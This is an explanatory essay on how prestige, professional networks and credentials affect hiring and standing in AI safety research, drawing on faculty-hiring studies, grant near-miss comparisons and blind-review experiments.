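# How prestige and professional networks shape entry into and standing within AI safety research

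## How people enter AI safety research, and what prestige means there

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Technical researchers run experiments on AI models or work on the mathematics of how future models might behave. Others work on policy, law and advocacy. The field is small, and newcomers mostly enter through selective fellowships, personal recommendations and junior posts at a few well-known organisations. Selectors have far more applicants than they can examine closely, so they rely on quick signs of promise, such as a famous university, a past employer or a referee whose name they know. Sociologists of science have long asked whether such signs pick out better researchers, but hardly anyone has measured this in AI safety.

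### The field and its routes in

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes similar growth, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

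These are rough numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its figure for each organisation on what it calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at the team page, LinkedIn and recent output. One commenter thought the figures for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) surprisingly low. Another noticed that the new edition had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that a cruder model of the past explained part of the rise, which weakens that inference. Another hint of an undercount is that 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot Impact, a provider of introductory courses, with nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles, which would be almost the whole field. Either BlueDot defines an AI safety role broadly or the headcount is low, and quite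 possibly both are true. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, lists a reasonably reliable 2026 estimate among the things somebody should publish.

The researchers work at companies, government institutes, non-profits and universities. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have safety teams, and the best known are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute has the largest technical staff in the 2025 count, at 50. Non-profits include METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an untrustworthy model under control. Universities host groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, along with many built around a single professor. Roughly four in five of the technical organisations on the list have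 ten people or fewer. One hire can change the whole group at that size, which helps explain why employers are cautious about people they don't know.

Funding is even more concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic funding, according to an estimate in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants in the area. Many funders and researchers have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and that took up AI risk early. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives METR as an example of how organisations in the field are connected. METR began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and has hired from frontier companies, Coefficient Giving and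 80,000 Hours. Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from within the same network. An applicant's referee, prospective employer and eventual funder may well know one another.

An older guide, *AI safety researcher career review*, described the usual first step into the field as a PhD in machine learning "at a good school". Fellowships have since become the default, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. These are fixed-term research placements, commonly a few months long, under an established mentor. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated September 2026) sorts the ways in into a "readiness grid". The bottom row holds things anyone can start this week, such as self-study, a hackathon or a university reading group. Introductory courses like BlueDot's come next, followed by first research projects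 with a mentor, through programmes such as SPAR or LASR Labs. The top row holds the most competitive fellowships, including MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and the schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) run for outsiders.

The author filled in the grid with the help of an AI model and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". One reader immediately objected that two of the programmes, which the reader described as part-time and unpaid, did not belong in the same box as ERA, a full-time paid fellowship. Both clearly have a ranking of programmes in mind, but neither has figures on what each programme's graduates went on to produce.

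Competition is stiff at every stage. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished figures cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Still, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026, about twice the field's estimated headcount in 2025. Some will return to a degree or another career, and the rest will apply for jobs alongside people who never held a fellowship. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study of hiring, found one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post, and includes reports of reviewers spending 30 seconds on a CV. That is enough time to see where an applicant studied, but not to judge their research.

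### Prestige, credentials and capital

Prestige is the esteem attached to an institution or a person, as distinct from the measured quality of the work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* relies on prestige when it says that anyone who could get into a "top 10" machine learning PhD is on track to lead research. This test considers whether someone could be admitted, not what they would learn during the PhD or the quality of any particular piece of work.

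A credential is a record that others can check quickly, such as a degree, a past employer, or a completed MATS fellowship. Some credentials carry much more prestige than others, and a little-known university can provide a fine education that adds no prestige to a CV.

Standing is the attention, trust and influence a person's work receives once they are in the field. People can have it without formal credentials. Chris Olah, one of the founders of research into the internal workings of neural networks, has neither a PhD nor an undergraduate degree; he did machine learning research on his own before an internship at Google Brain, as *AI safety researcher career review* recounts. People who think credentials don't matter in AI safety often cite him. His case shows that it is possible to enter the field without a degree, but not how many equally able people without degrees never got in.

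The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people hold capital in forms besides money and can, under some conditions, convert one form into another. One form he named, social capital, is among the main assets in AI safety research. It consists of the advantages that come from whom one knows, such as references, introductions and early news of a vacancy. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team, Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger from the internet has to be vetted from scratch, while someone he already knows is "just so much easier". He was describing the effort of vetting and did not claim that his acquaintances were better researchers. A selector short of time might sensibly prefer the known candidate even if the average stranger were just as good.

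Cultural capital is the advantage of knowing a group's vocabulary, texts, manners and expected opinions. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to probe candidates' values but in practice picked up familiarity with the community: which events candidates had been to, which programmes they had joined, and whether they used the right terms easily. A student who had spent a year in a university AI safety group would do much better on these questions than a public health official with twenty years' experience. The study can establish that such screening happens but not how common it is, because it draws on only 25 new interviews, seven of them with organisation leaders and talent practitioners, and most of the job-seekers came forward after reading an earlier article on problems with hiring. Bourdieu also counted educational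 qualifications as cultural capital. Keeping them separate is more useful here because an employer can check a degree in a minute but can only form an impression of whether someone talks like an insider.

Cumulative advantage is the process by which early recognition brings resources that produce further recognition. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, named it after the line in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. He started with how scientists receive credit. When a famous scientist and an obscure one work together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets more than a fair share of the credit. FORRT's glossary entry *Matthew effect (in science)* summarises how small early differences can grow into large ones over a career.

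Something similar seems to happen with fellowships. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) includes a researcher who already had a PhD from King's College London and two earlier technical safety fellowships, LASR and MATS. Each award may have helped him win the next, or four sets of selectors may have independently recognized a good researcher, and his profile fits both explanations equally well.

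Merton also used the term "forty-first chair" for the place occupied by people who never got one of the Académie française's 40 seats. The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* lists Descartes, Pascal, Flaubert and Proust among them. Some missed out because the Academy judged badly, but with a fixed number of seats, even perfect judges would have to turn away people as good as some of those they admit. A fellowship with 40 places and several thousand applicants also turns away such people, probably many of them. The credential then separates people whose work the selectors could barely tell apart.

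### Three questions about a credential

People who argue over whether credentials matter are often answering different questions. One is whether people with a credential do better work on average than people without it. Another is whether a selector who has seen an applicant's work learns anything more from the credential. A third is whether the credential causes better work by bringing money, mentors and time.

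A recruiter who has only CVs needs to know only how well a credential correlates with research quality. Once applicants submit work, the recruiter also needs to know how much information the credential adds to that work, which can be much less than the correlation suggests. In an invented example, a degree from a famous university correlates 0.3 with research quality among all applicants to a programme. A work sample, which is a short research task that the programme sets and marks, correlates 0.5 with quality. The degree and the sample correlate 0.4 with each other, since people who get into famous universities also tend to do well on set tasks.

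Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in quality that a measure accounts for. The degree alone explains 9%, and the sample alone explains 25%. One might expect the two together to explain 34%, but they overlap, and the standard formula for two correlated predictors takes the overlap out:

(0.09 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) = 0.22 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.262

Together, the degree and the sample explain about 26% of the variance. The degree explains 9% on its own but adds only about one percentage point to what the sample explains. If the two correlated at 0.6, the degree would add nothing, because the sample's correlation with the outcome (0.5) multiplied by 0.6 equals the degree's correlation with the outcome (0.3).

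Whether selectors who see work samples should ignore the degree depends on how well they read the samples. Suppose a hurried marker's verdict correlates only 0.2 with quality. (The same carelessness would cut the verdict's correlation with the degree to 0.16.) The verdict alone then explains 4% of the variation in quality, and adding the degree raises that to about 11%. The degree now adds some seven percentage points instead of one, only because the sample was read less carefully. This is a reason to use credentials where assessment is poor, and also a reason to read more carefully. Reviewers give some CVs half a minute, so poor assessment may describe a good deal of the first-round screening in AI safety.

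The sums assume the marker doesn't know about the degree. If the university's name is at the top of the page, it can influence the marker's opinion of the work, and the programme then counts the degree twice.

Good work by MATS alumni doesn't show whether the programme improved its fellows or selected people who were already good. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows ten weeks with mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Stipend and computing together come to about $30,000 over the ten weeks, and this support probably does improve fellows' research. The distinction matters little to an employer, since the alumni are good either way, but it matters a lot to a funder. If the fellowship mainly improves people, more places would mean more good research,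 and the applicants who narrowly missed would have gained about as much as those who got in. If it mainly identifies people who would have flourished anyway, more places would mainly help employers find them. Comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it would help to separate the two effects, as would a lottery among the near-misses.

### What selection hides

Most data on this subject cover only the people who got in, such as a programme's alumni or a company's staff. This causes two statistical problems, each of which can make a useful measure look useless.

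Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when the data cover only people who passed selection. For example, a test might correlate 0.5 with later performance across all applicants to a programme that admits the top 10% of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, their spread among those admitted is about 41% of the spread among all applicants. Other things that affect performance, such as stamina or luck with a project, vary nearly as much as before, so the correlation among those admitted drops to about 0.23. At an acceptance rate of 3%, it would be about 0.20.

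Small cohorts make it even harder to tell whether a test works. With 40 fellows, an observed correlation of 0.23 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.50. An evaluator would have to report no significant relation between test scores and performance, even for a test that worked well.

Selecting on several measures at once can even reverse a correlation. If the programme in the earlier example adds the degree and work sample scores with equal weight and admits the top 10%, an applicant from an obscure university needs an outstanding sample to get in, while one from a famous university needs only a good one. The correlation between degree and sample, which was 0.4 among applicants, therefore becomes about −0.43 among those admitted. The degree's correlation with quality falls from 0.3 to about −0.06, and the sample's falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

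Across the whole applicant pool, a degree from a famous university still predicts higher quality. Among this programme's alumni, though, fellows from famous universities did slightly worse than the rest, if anything, so someone who studied only the alumni might wrongly advise the programme to ignore universities or even prefer obscure ones. The programme weighted the degree and the sample equally, but the best prediction of quality from these two measures gives the sample nearly four times the weight of the degree. With those weights, the degree's correlation among the admitted would have been about +0.07. When a credential looks harmful among the people admitted, selectors may have given it too much weight. They can't tell how useful it was for choosing applicants without outcomes for the people they turned away, and few programmes look for those.

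### What counts as good research

These calculations all assume that quality can be measured. In practice, researchers use proxies for it, and prestige can influence each one.

Citations are the easiest sign of prestige to count, but they record attention, which Merton argued goes disproportionately to people who are already eminent. They may also miss influence in AI safety, where much of the work appears as preprints and forum posts that readers can absorb without formally citing. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference, and that there is less reason to publish formally if one's influence depends on likes there. Researchers have an advantage on Twitter if they have a large following or a famous employer whose account reposts their papers.

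Publication at a major machine learning conference at least means that reviewers have read the paper. But many capable people in AI safety don't submit. Non-academic researchers gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reasons that included not knowing how to write a machine learning paper and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A former OpenAI employee said that the company's policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers before release, mostly for how they would look. A thin publication record can therefore mean that a researcher's work is weak, that their employer keeps research in-house, or that they had no colleague who knew the conventions, as they would in a well-connected university group.

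A mentor who has met a fellow every week for ten weeks can rate them on things that citation counts don't show, such as who had the idea and who only ran the code. But the mentor often chose the fellow, perhaps partly for an impressive CV, and has some interest in believing the choice was good. If a famous degree raises both the chance of admission and the mentor's later opinion, it will appear to predict performance whether or not it does. Mentors also differ in how generously they rate, and each sees only a few fellows.

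That leaves the judgement of independent experts, which can depend on who the author is, even though it sounds like the best standard. The MIT Press Reader retells Merton's story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was accidentally left off a manuscript he sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then accepted the same text after learning who had written it.

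Experts in AI safety disagree about what is worth doing. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that, whatever they work on, someone in the field will probably think it useless. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside a neural network) "misguided", and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers who share them. If he is right, a review panel drawn from the most respected organisations would rate interpretability papers highly partly because those organisations are respected, but if he is wrong, a panel he chose would mark down good work. Hiding authors' names from reviewers would not solve this problem, because a paper's topic and vocabulary still show which camp it comes from.

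Fellowship programmes often report the share of alumni who now work in AI safety. This is a fair measure of whether people stay in the field. It is circular as a measure of quality, because employers in the field take the fellowship's name into account when they decide whom to hire.

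## University prestige and research output in academic careers

The fullest evidence on prestige and research output comes from academic careers, because professors are better documented than almost any other researchers. Universities list their professors and where each earned a doctorate, and anyone can count the papers. Much of this evidence comes from computer science, the discipline closest to AI safety. A small set of universities trains most professors. It is much less clear whether those professors publish more because they are better researchers, since they also tend to work in places with more money and more students.

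### Who hires whose graduates

A committee that hires another university's graduate shows that it thinks well of the training there. *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) used thousands of these decisions to rank universities. In *Clauset study*, a University of Colorado news item published by CU Connections, Clauset described the method as resting on "expert evaluations of educational outcomes", with hiring committees as the experts.

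The method ranks universities in the order that leaves the fewest people working at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. In an invented example with three universities and 17 graduates, University A has placed six graduates at B and four at C, B has placed one at A and five at C, and C has placed one at B. If the order is A, B, C, only two of the 17 moved up. Any other order raises that number to at least six, so A, B, C is the ranking. With hundreds of departments, there are far too many orders to try them all, so a computer searches for a good one.

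The three authors collected their records by hand from web pages, according to Netzschleuder, an online catalogue of network data. The records cover 205 computer science departments, 112 business schools and 144 history departments. *Core–periphery structure in directed networks* describes the computer science part as having 5,032 professors, 87% of whom earned their doctorates at a university in the sample. Clauset and a co-author reported in Slate (2015) that a quarter of universities accounted for 71 to 86% of tenure-track professors in the three fields. Eighteen universities had trained half of the computer science professors.

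*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers almost the whole American system, with data on 295,089 professors at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. Of the professors with American doctorates, 80% earned them at about a fifth of the universities. More than one in eight trained at Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison or Stanford.

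For the ranking they used an algorithm called SpringRank, which gives each university a score and treats every hire as a spring that pulls the doctoral university one point above the employer. For each hire, the algorithm takes the doctoral university's score, subtracts the employer's score and then subtracts one. It squares the result, and picks the scores that make the sum of the squares as small as possible. A hire by a high-scoring university therefore raises the graduate's university further than a hire by a low-scoring one. In mathematics and computing, 13% of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. (The authors published no separate figure for computer science in their main results.)

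Ranking universities by where their graduates get jobs, then reporting that graduates of high-ranking universities get better jobs, is somewhat circular, because any set of hires, even a random one, has some best-fitting order. To account for this, Wapman and colleagues shuffled the hires 1,000 times, keeping fixed the number of graduates each university placed and the number of professors each employed, and re-ranked the universities each time. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields.

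The data can't show a graduate's odds of becoming a professor, because they record where professors trained but not how many doctorates each university awarded. A university that trains very many people will supply many professors even if most of its graduates never get a post. The paper also warns that "pedigree is not destiny" and that the pattern shouldn't be used to predict individual careers.

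Hiring committees seem to care about the name of a candidate's university. Farrell, in *Academia is not a meritocracy*, quotes the 2015 study's conclusion that there is "a specific and significant preference for hiring faculty with prestigious doctorates", over and above differences in productivity. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, modelled the hiring of 2,659 computer scientists and found that the relative prestige of the hiring and doctoral universities and the candidate's publication output affected the outcome most directly. Neither result proves that committees were wrong to consider the university's name, because they had also read letters and heard job talks, and a count of papers is a crude substitute for that evidence.

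However, a hierarchy this steep could survive even if universities produced equally good graduates. *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) compares simulations in which past hires influence later ones. The rule that best reproduced the inequality of real networks made a university's chance of placing the next graduate proportional to the number it had already placed anywhere. Universities hardly change position under such rules. This is cumulative advantage among institutions, and from outside it would look much the same as a system that rewarded good training year after year.

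### The person or the place

*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) examines researchers' move from the university that trained them to the one that hired them, to separate the effects of ability and working conditions on output. It covers 2,453 computer science professors and over 200,000 papers, and groups professors into two sets of pairs. In one set, both professors worked at similarly prestigious departments but had doctorates of unequal prestige. In the other, they had similarly prestigious doctorates and similar records before the hire, but went to departments of unequal prestige. The study also matched pairs on age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training, then compared output over the five years after the hire.

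| What differed within the pair | Papers, first five years | New citations, first five years |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of doctorate | No significant difference (359 pairs; the more prestigious doctorate was ahead in 52.1%) | 301 more on average (129 pairs; ahead in 63.9%) |
| Prestige of employer | 5.1 more on average (194 pairs; the more prestigious employer was ahead in 57.4%) | 344 more on average, 112 more at the median (194 pairs) |

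Way and colleagues conclude that researchers' place of work, not their place of training, drives their productivity. The effect of workplace is reasonably well supported, although being ahead in 57% of pairs is a modest advantage. The claim that training has no effect is less well supported. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 47 to 57% around the 52.1% figure for training, and about 50 to 64% around the 57.4% figure for workplace. These intervals overlap, so on that measure the study hasn't shown that the employer matters more than the doctorate.

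Everyone in the sample was also already a professor, and this selection can make a doctorate from a famous university look less informative than it would be among all applicants. The finding is therefore more useful for comparing established professors than for screening job applicants.

The authors also tested whether professors at prestigious departments publish more because those departments hire people who were already prolific. Among 555 early-career professors, those hired by a department ten places higher in the ranking had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before the hire. The authors call this effect weak, but it amounts to between four and five papers over the roughly 165 places separating the middle of the top fifth of departments from the middle of the bottom fifth. The gap after hiring was 17 papers. By this rough estimate, selection could account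 for a quarter of the difference, and for more if prolific students speed up once they have their own groups.

Two other explanations fit the data less well. If departments pushed newcomers to meet a local standard, their output should have moved towards their colleagues' median, but only 39.1% moved that way. If prestigious departments got rid of less productive people, they should have lost more staff, but retention was about the same at every level of prestige. Productivity also predicted only weakly who stayed (AUC 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). The remaining explanation was working conditions. Professors published more in departments with more doctoral students per professor, though the extra papers were not necessarily better cited.

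According to *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute the dominance of elite universities to their funded students and postdoctoral researchers, not to talent. They used productivity data on 78,000 professors in 25 disciplines. They also matched 778 mid-career professors in pairs, in which one moved to a university with more funded students and postdoctoral researchers and the other to a university with fewer. More funded researchers meant bigger groups, and group size accounted for the link between prestige and output.

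In a laboratory science, the professor's name goes on most of the group's papers, so a professor with eight students who each finish one paper a year has eight papers, while an equally good professor with three such students has three. But a prestigious department presumably attracts stronger students as well as more of them, and Way and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of student quality. Professors who move to richer universities also aren't a random sample of professors.

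Some studies suggest that output also depends on the individual researcher. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), also on computer scientists, found that graduates of elite departments started their careers more productive, and that only the later growth in their output was associated with their current workplace. *The European research elite* (2025), which covers 11 countries, found that institutional characteristics did little to predict who became a top performer. That fits an old idea in the sociology of science that a few people have a "sacred spark" and would publish a great deal anywhere. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,000 late-career scientists and found that hardly anyone rose from the bottom productivity class to the top. Either a lifelong spark or a lifelong post in a well-funded department would produce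 that pattern, and the study had no data on working conditions to distinguish between them.

Prestige is more strongly linked to citations than to the number of papers a researcher publishes. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* compares researchers in six scientific fields over the first 15 years of their careers. Those at elite institutions had published 8.5% more papers than the others (21.8 against 20.1) but had received 62.1% more citations, before any adjustment for collaborators. In the 2019 pairs, too, a prestigious doctorate brought extra citations but not extra papers. Better work could explain the extra citations, but so could readers paying more attention to famous names, as some reviewers do when they can see who wrote a paper.

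*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (October 2026) ties the most cited work closely to the institution. Professors in the United States who trained abroad produce 0.09 more papers a year in the most cited 1% than their colleagues, but 96% of that advantage disappears among professors of the same rank, field and university in the same year. Their lead in total papers falls only from 1.13 a year to 0.89.

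The study measures where highly cited work happens, but professors were not randomly assigned to universities. The most obvious explanation for its findings is that good universities help produce highly cited research. Each university may also hire people of similar ability, regardless of where they trained, in which case comparing colleagues would hide a real difference between people.

### Letters, test scores and famous colleges

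Most selectors in AI safety assess people early in their careers, so studies of doctoral admissions are closer to their problem. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to one top American economics programme from 2013 to 2019. They looked up where the applicants went and counted enrolment at a top-ten programme as a success, which about 20.7% achieved.

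The researchers reduced each application to two scores. An objective score combined the three parts of the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admission. A subjective score combined referees' tick-box answers with features of their letters, such as length and word choice. Both scores predicted admission, but the subjective score was the better predictor. By the study's coefficients, an applicant who was average on both had about a 13% chance of admission. Raising either score alone by one standard deviation increased that chance, to 25% for the objective score and 32% for the subjective score.

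The letters were surprisingly informative, given that referees have every reason to exaggerate. More than half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group. Applicants whose letters used more positive words were less likely to be admitted, perhaps because referees with little to report fill the space with praise. Referees who wrote several letters tended to be more highly ranked economists. Their letters had more influence, and their ratings tracked applicants' test scores more closely than those of referees who wrote only once. Referees with five or more letters made up 7% of all referees and wrote 31% of the letters. Even a very good student can't easily get a letter from one of these referees if none of them teach at the student's college.

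Graduates of "Ivy Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) made up 9.5% of the applicants, and 44.4% got into a top-ten programme. That implies a rate of about 18% for everyone else. Higher test scores explain little of the gap. American men in the pool averaged the 92nd percentile on the quantitative test and the 90th on the verbal. Both scores were within about two points of the Ivy Plus averages, but only 26% of these men got in.

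Bai and colleagues then found that letters and test scores from the time of application both correlated with getting an assistant professorship at a top department five or six years later. After they controlled for the rank of the doctoral programme, only the letters still correlated with getting such a job. An Ivy Plus degree had a larger effect than either letters or scores. Bai and colleagues could not reject the view that committees use the college's name efficiently and fairly, since the people it favours go on to succeed.

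But job offers are a partly circular measure here, as they are for fellowships, because the people who hire assistant professors also know which college a candidate went to and may know the same referees. Later publications would be a better test, although the work on professors suggests that even those depend on where the person gets a job.

In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) tested whether admissions data predicted the later careers of people who had trained as both doctors and researchers. They studied 4,659 alumni from a national survey and 593 graduates of two programmes, Penn and Albert Einstein, with fuller records. The predictors were college grades, scores on the medical admission test, time out since college and demographic details, plus the admissions committee's overall score for the Penn and Einstein graduates. None of these, alone or in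 combination, predicted performance in the programme, the choice of a research-oriented workplace, or the share of time people spent on research. In the Penn and Einstein data, even publications during the PhD did not predict who ended up in a research-oriented workplace.

Everyone in the data had been admitted, so range restriction applies strongly, and the results don't show that admissions committees might as well choose at random. Brass and colleagues compared the top and bottom fifths on each measure, but both groups had already passed a demanding selection, and the people in the bottom fifth presumably had other strengths that persuaded the committee. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes* reports a similar null result from Vanderbilt University and acknowledges that it can't be generalized to scores outside the range of the students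 who enrolled.

The same problem appears in economics. Bai and colleagues point out that GRE scores did not predict job success in earlier studies of admitted economics students, while a large review covering a broader range of people found that the scores do predict later performance.

A committee can still learn from the medical study that a few extra points on a test are no reason to prefer one candidate to another once all the remaining candidates are as strong as the people it usually admits. The study did not measure university prestige, so it has no direct bearing on famous universities.

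### Winning or losing by a hair

Researchers can see the effect of early recognition on a career more clearly by comparing grant applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. A different reviewer might have swapped them, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the award.

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who narrowly won a grant in a Dutch programme with those who narrowly missed one. Over the following eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much research money as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. The study found no evidence that the winners had pulled ahead by achieving more with the first grant, and having won seemed to be an asset in itself. Part of the gap, though, arose because the losers applied for further grants less often.

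In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) similarly compared junior applicants to the US National Institutes of Health who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's system by more than 10%. But the near-missers who stayed went on to write papers with more impact than the narrow winners did, which seems to contradict the earlier finding.

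Some of that advantage could arise because weaker researchers dropped out of the near-miss group. In a hypothetical example, a group of 100 winners and a group of 100 near-missers would each produce 50 highly cited papers, or 0.5 per person. If ten near-missers who would have produced none quit, the other 90 would average 0.56, which is 11% higher even though nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing weak performers from the winners' group too, and some of the advantage remained. They think the setback itself made people work better, which may be right, but their correction depends on guessing which winners would have quit if they had narrowly missed.

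The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because the Dutch one measured money and the American one measured the impact of papers. A narrow win could well bring a researcher more funding without leading to better research. If so, later funders who see the first grant on a CV are giving it more weight than it deserves. In both studies, some of the losing applicants withdrew. Something similar may happen to professors. Wapman and colleagues found that professors trained at universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the professoriate in any year as those trained at the universities that train the most. However, the data don't give reasons for leaving, and they count a move to industry as leaving.

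### From professors to AI safety researchers

The finding that seems most likely to hold in AI safety is that a person's output depends partly on where they work. Students and postdoctoral researchers provide much of a professor's labour, and research engineers do similar work in AI safety. Access to computing power also depends on the workplace. MATS fellows get an allowance for it, while someone working alone may have almost none. Staff at frontier AI companies can also study models that outsiders can't. Professors with fewer students still write papers, though fewer of them, whereas some experiments are impossible without enough computing power. The workplace may therefore affect output more in AI safety than in universities, but this is a guess, because the studies of professors did not measure access to computing.

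For this reason, Way and colleagues advise against directly comparing the productivity of professors at different universities. The advice applies at least as well to an AI safety employer comparing a candidate from a large company with one from a two-person non-profit. The employer could more fairly compare each candidate with others who had the same resources, or give both the same task.

The time scales of these studies fit AI safety less well. Way and colleagues followed people for five years after they were hired, and the Dutch study for eight. Headcounts for 2022 and 2025 suggest that more than 60% of the people in AI safety had arrived within about three years. Few of them have a record long enough to show much about their ability. Early advantages have had less time to build up, but selectors also have less evidence to judge people by besides the credentials they arrived with.

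Academic posts also have unusually low turnover. Of the early-career computer scientists in the 2019 study, 71.9% were still at their first university in 2017, so one lucky placement can shape a whole career. AI safety has few tenured posts, and many people enter through short fellowships, after which they must apply again. This makes a bad early decision easier to recover from, at least for those who can afford to keep trying. But each new application also gives selectors another chance to favour someone for their most recent credential, and the Dutch grants suggest that this can greatly help a person who only narrowly won the first time.

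## How authors' names and affiliations affect judgements of research

An experimenter can separate the effect of a researcher's name from the quality of the work by showing the name to some reviewers of a paper and hiding it from others. Career data can't show which of the two explains prestigious researchers' extra citations, because their papers nearly always carry their names.

### Experiments that show or hide the author

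Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review submissions. Reviewers know who wrote a submission in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran both systems at once at a conference on web search and data mining. They split 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all 500 papers got two reviews from each group.

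When blind reviewers rated papers equally, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers from famous authors and institutions. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author (someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference), 1.58 times as high for one from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review would have about a 40% chance if it came from a top-50 university and 47% if it came from one of those companies. Both groups of reviewers gave about the same average scores, so higher scores for these papers probably meant lower scores for others.

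These figures may overstate the effect of names on judgement. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired its author. The figures also rely on a rough measure of quality. Tomkins and colleagues averaged the verdicts of each paper's two blind reviewers, but pairs of blind reviewers agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If papers from the big companies really were better, this measure would miss part of the difference, and the calculation would attribute that part to favouritism.

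*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Each reviewer saw one author's name or neither. In the cleanest comparison, nobody saw a name until they had agreed to review.

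| Author named on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| Nobody | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These differences are very large for an identical text. Affiliation can't explain them, since both men had the same one, and reviewers were unlikely to be currying favour because Smith would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which one good impression influences all the others. Reviewers who saw Smith's name even rated the figures and tables higher. A reviewer might sensibly trust a laureate on things they can't check, such as how carefully he handled the data, but they could judge the figures and tables for themselves.

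In two further groups, the invitation to review named the author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed when the author named was Smith and 28.5% when it was Inoua. Reviewers who agreed knowing Inoua's name were less harsh than those who learned it later. His disadvantage compared with anonymity was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. Ordinary single-blind review may therefore help famous authors more consistently than it hurts unknown ones.

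The experiment used one finance paper, and reviewers who saw no author's name were split almost evenly over whether to reject it, so a name could easily sway the decision. Few selectors compare a Nobel laureate with a near-unknown. The gap in prestige between a respected safety researcher and a new fellow is much smaller, so its effect is presumably smaller too.

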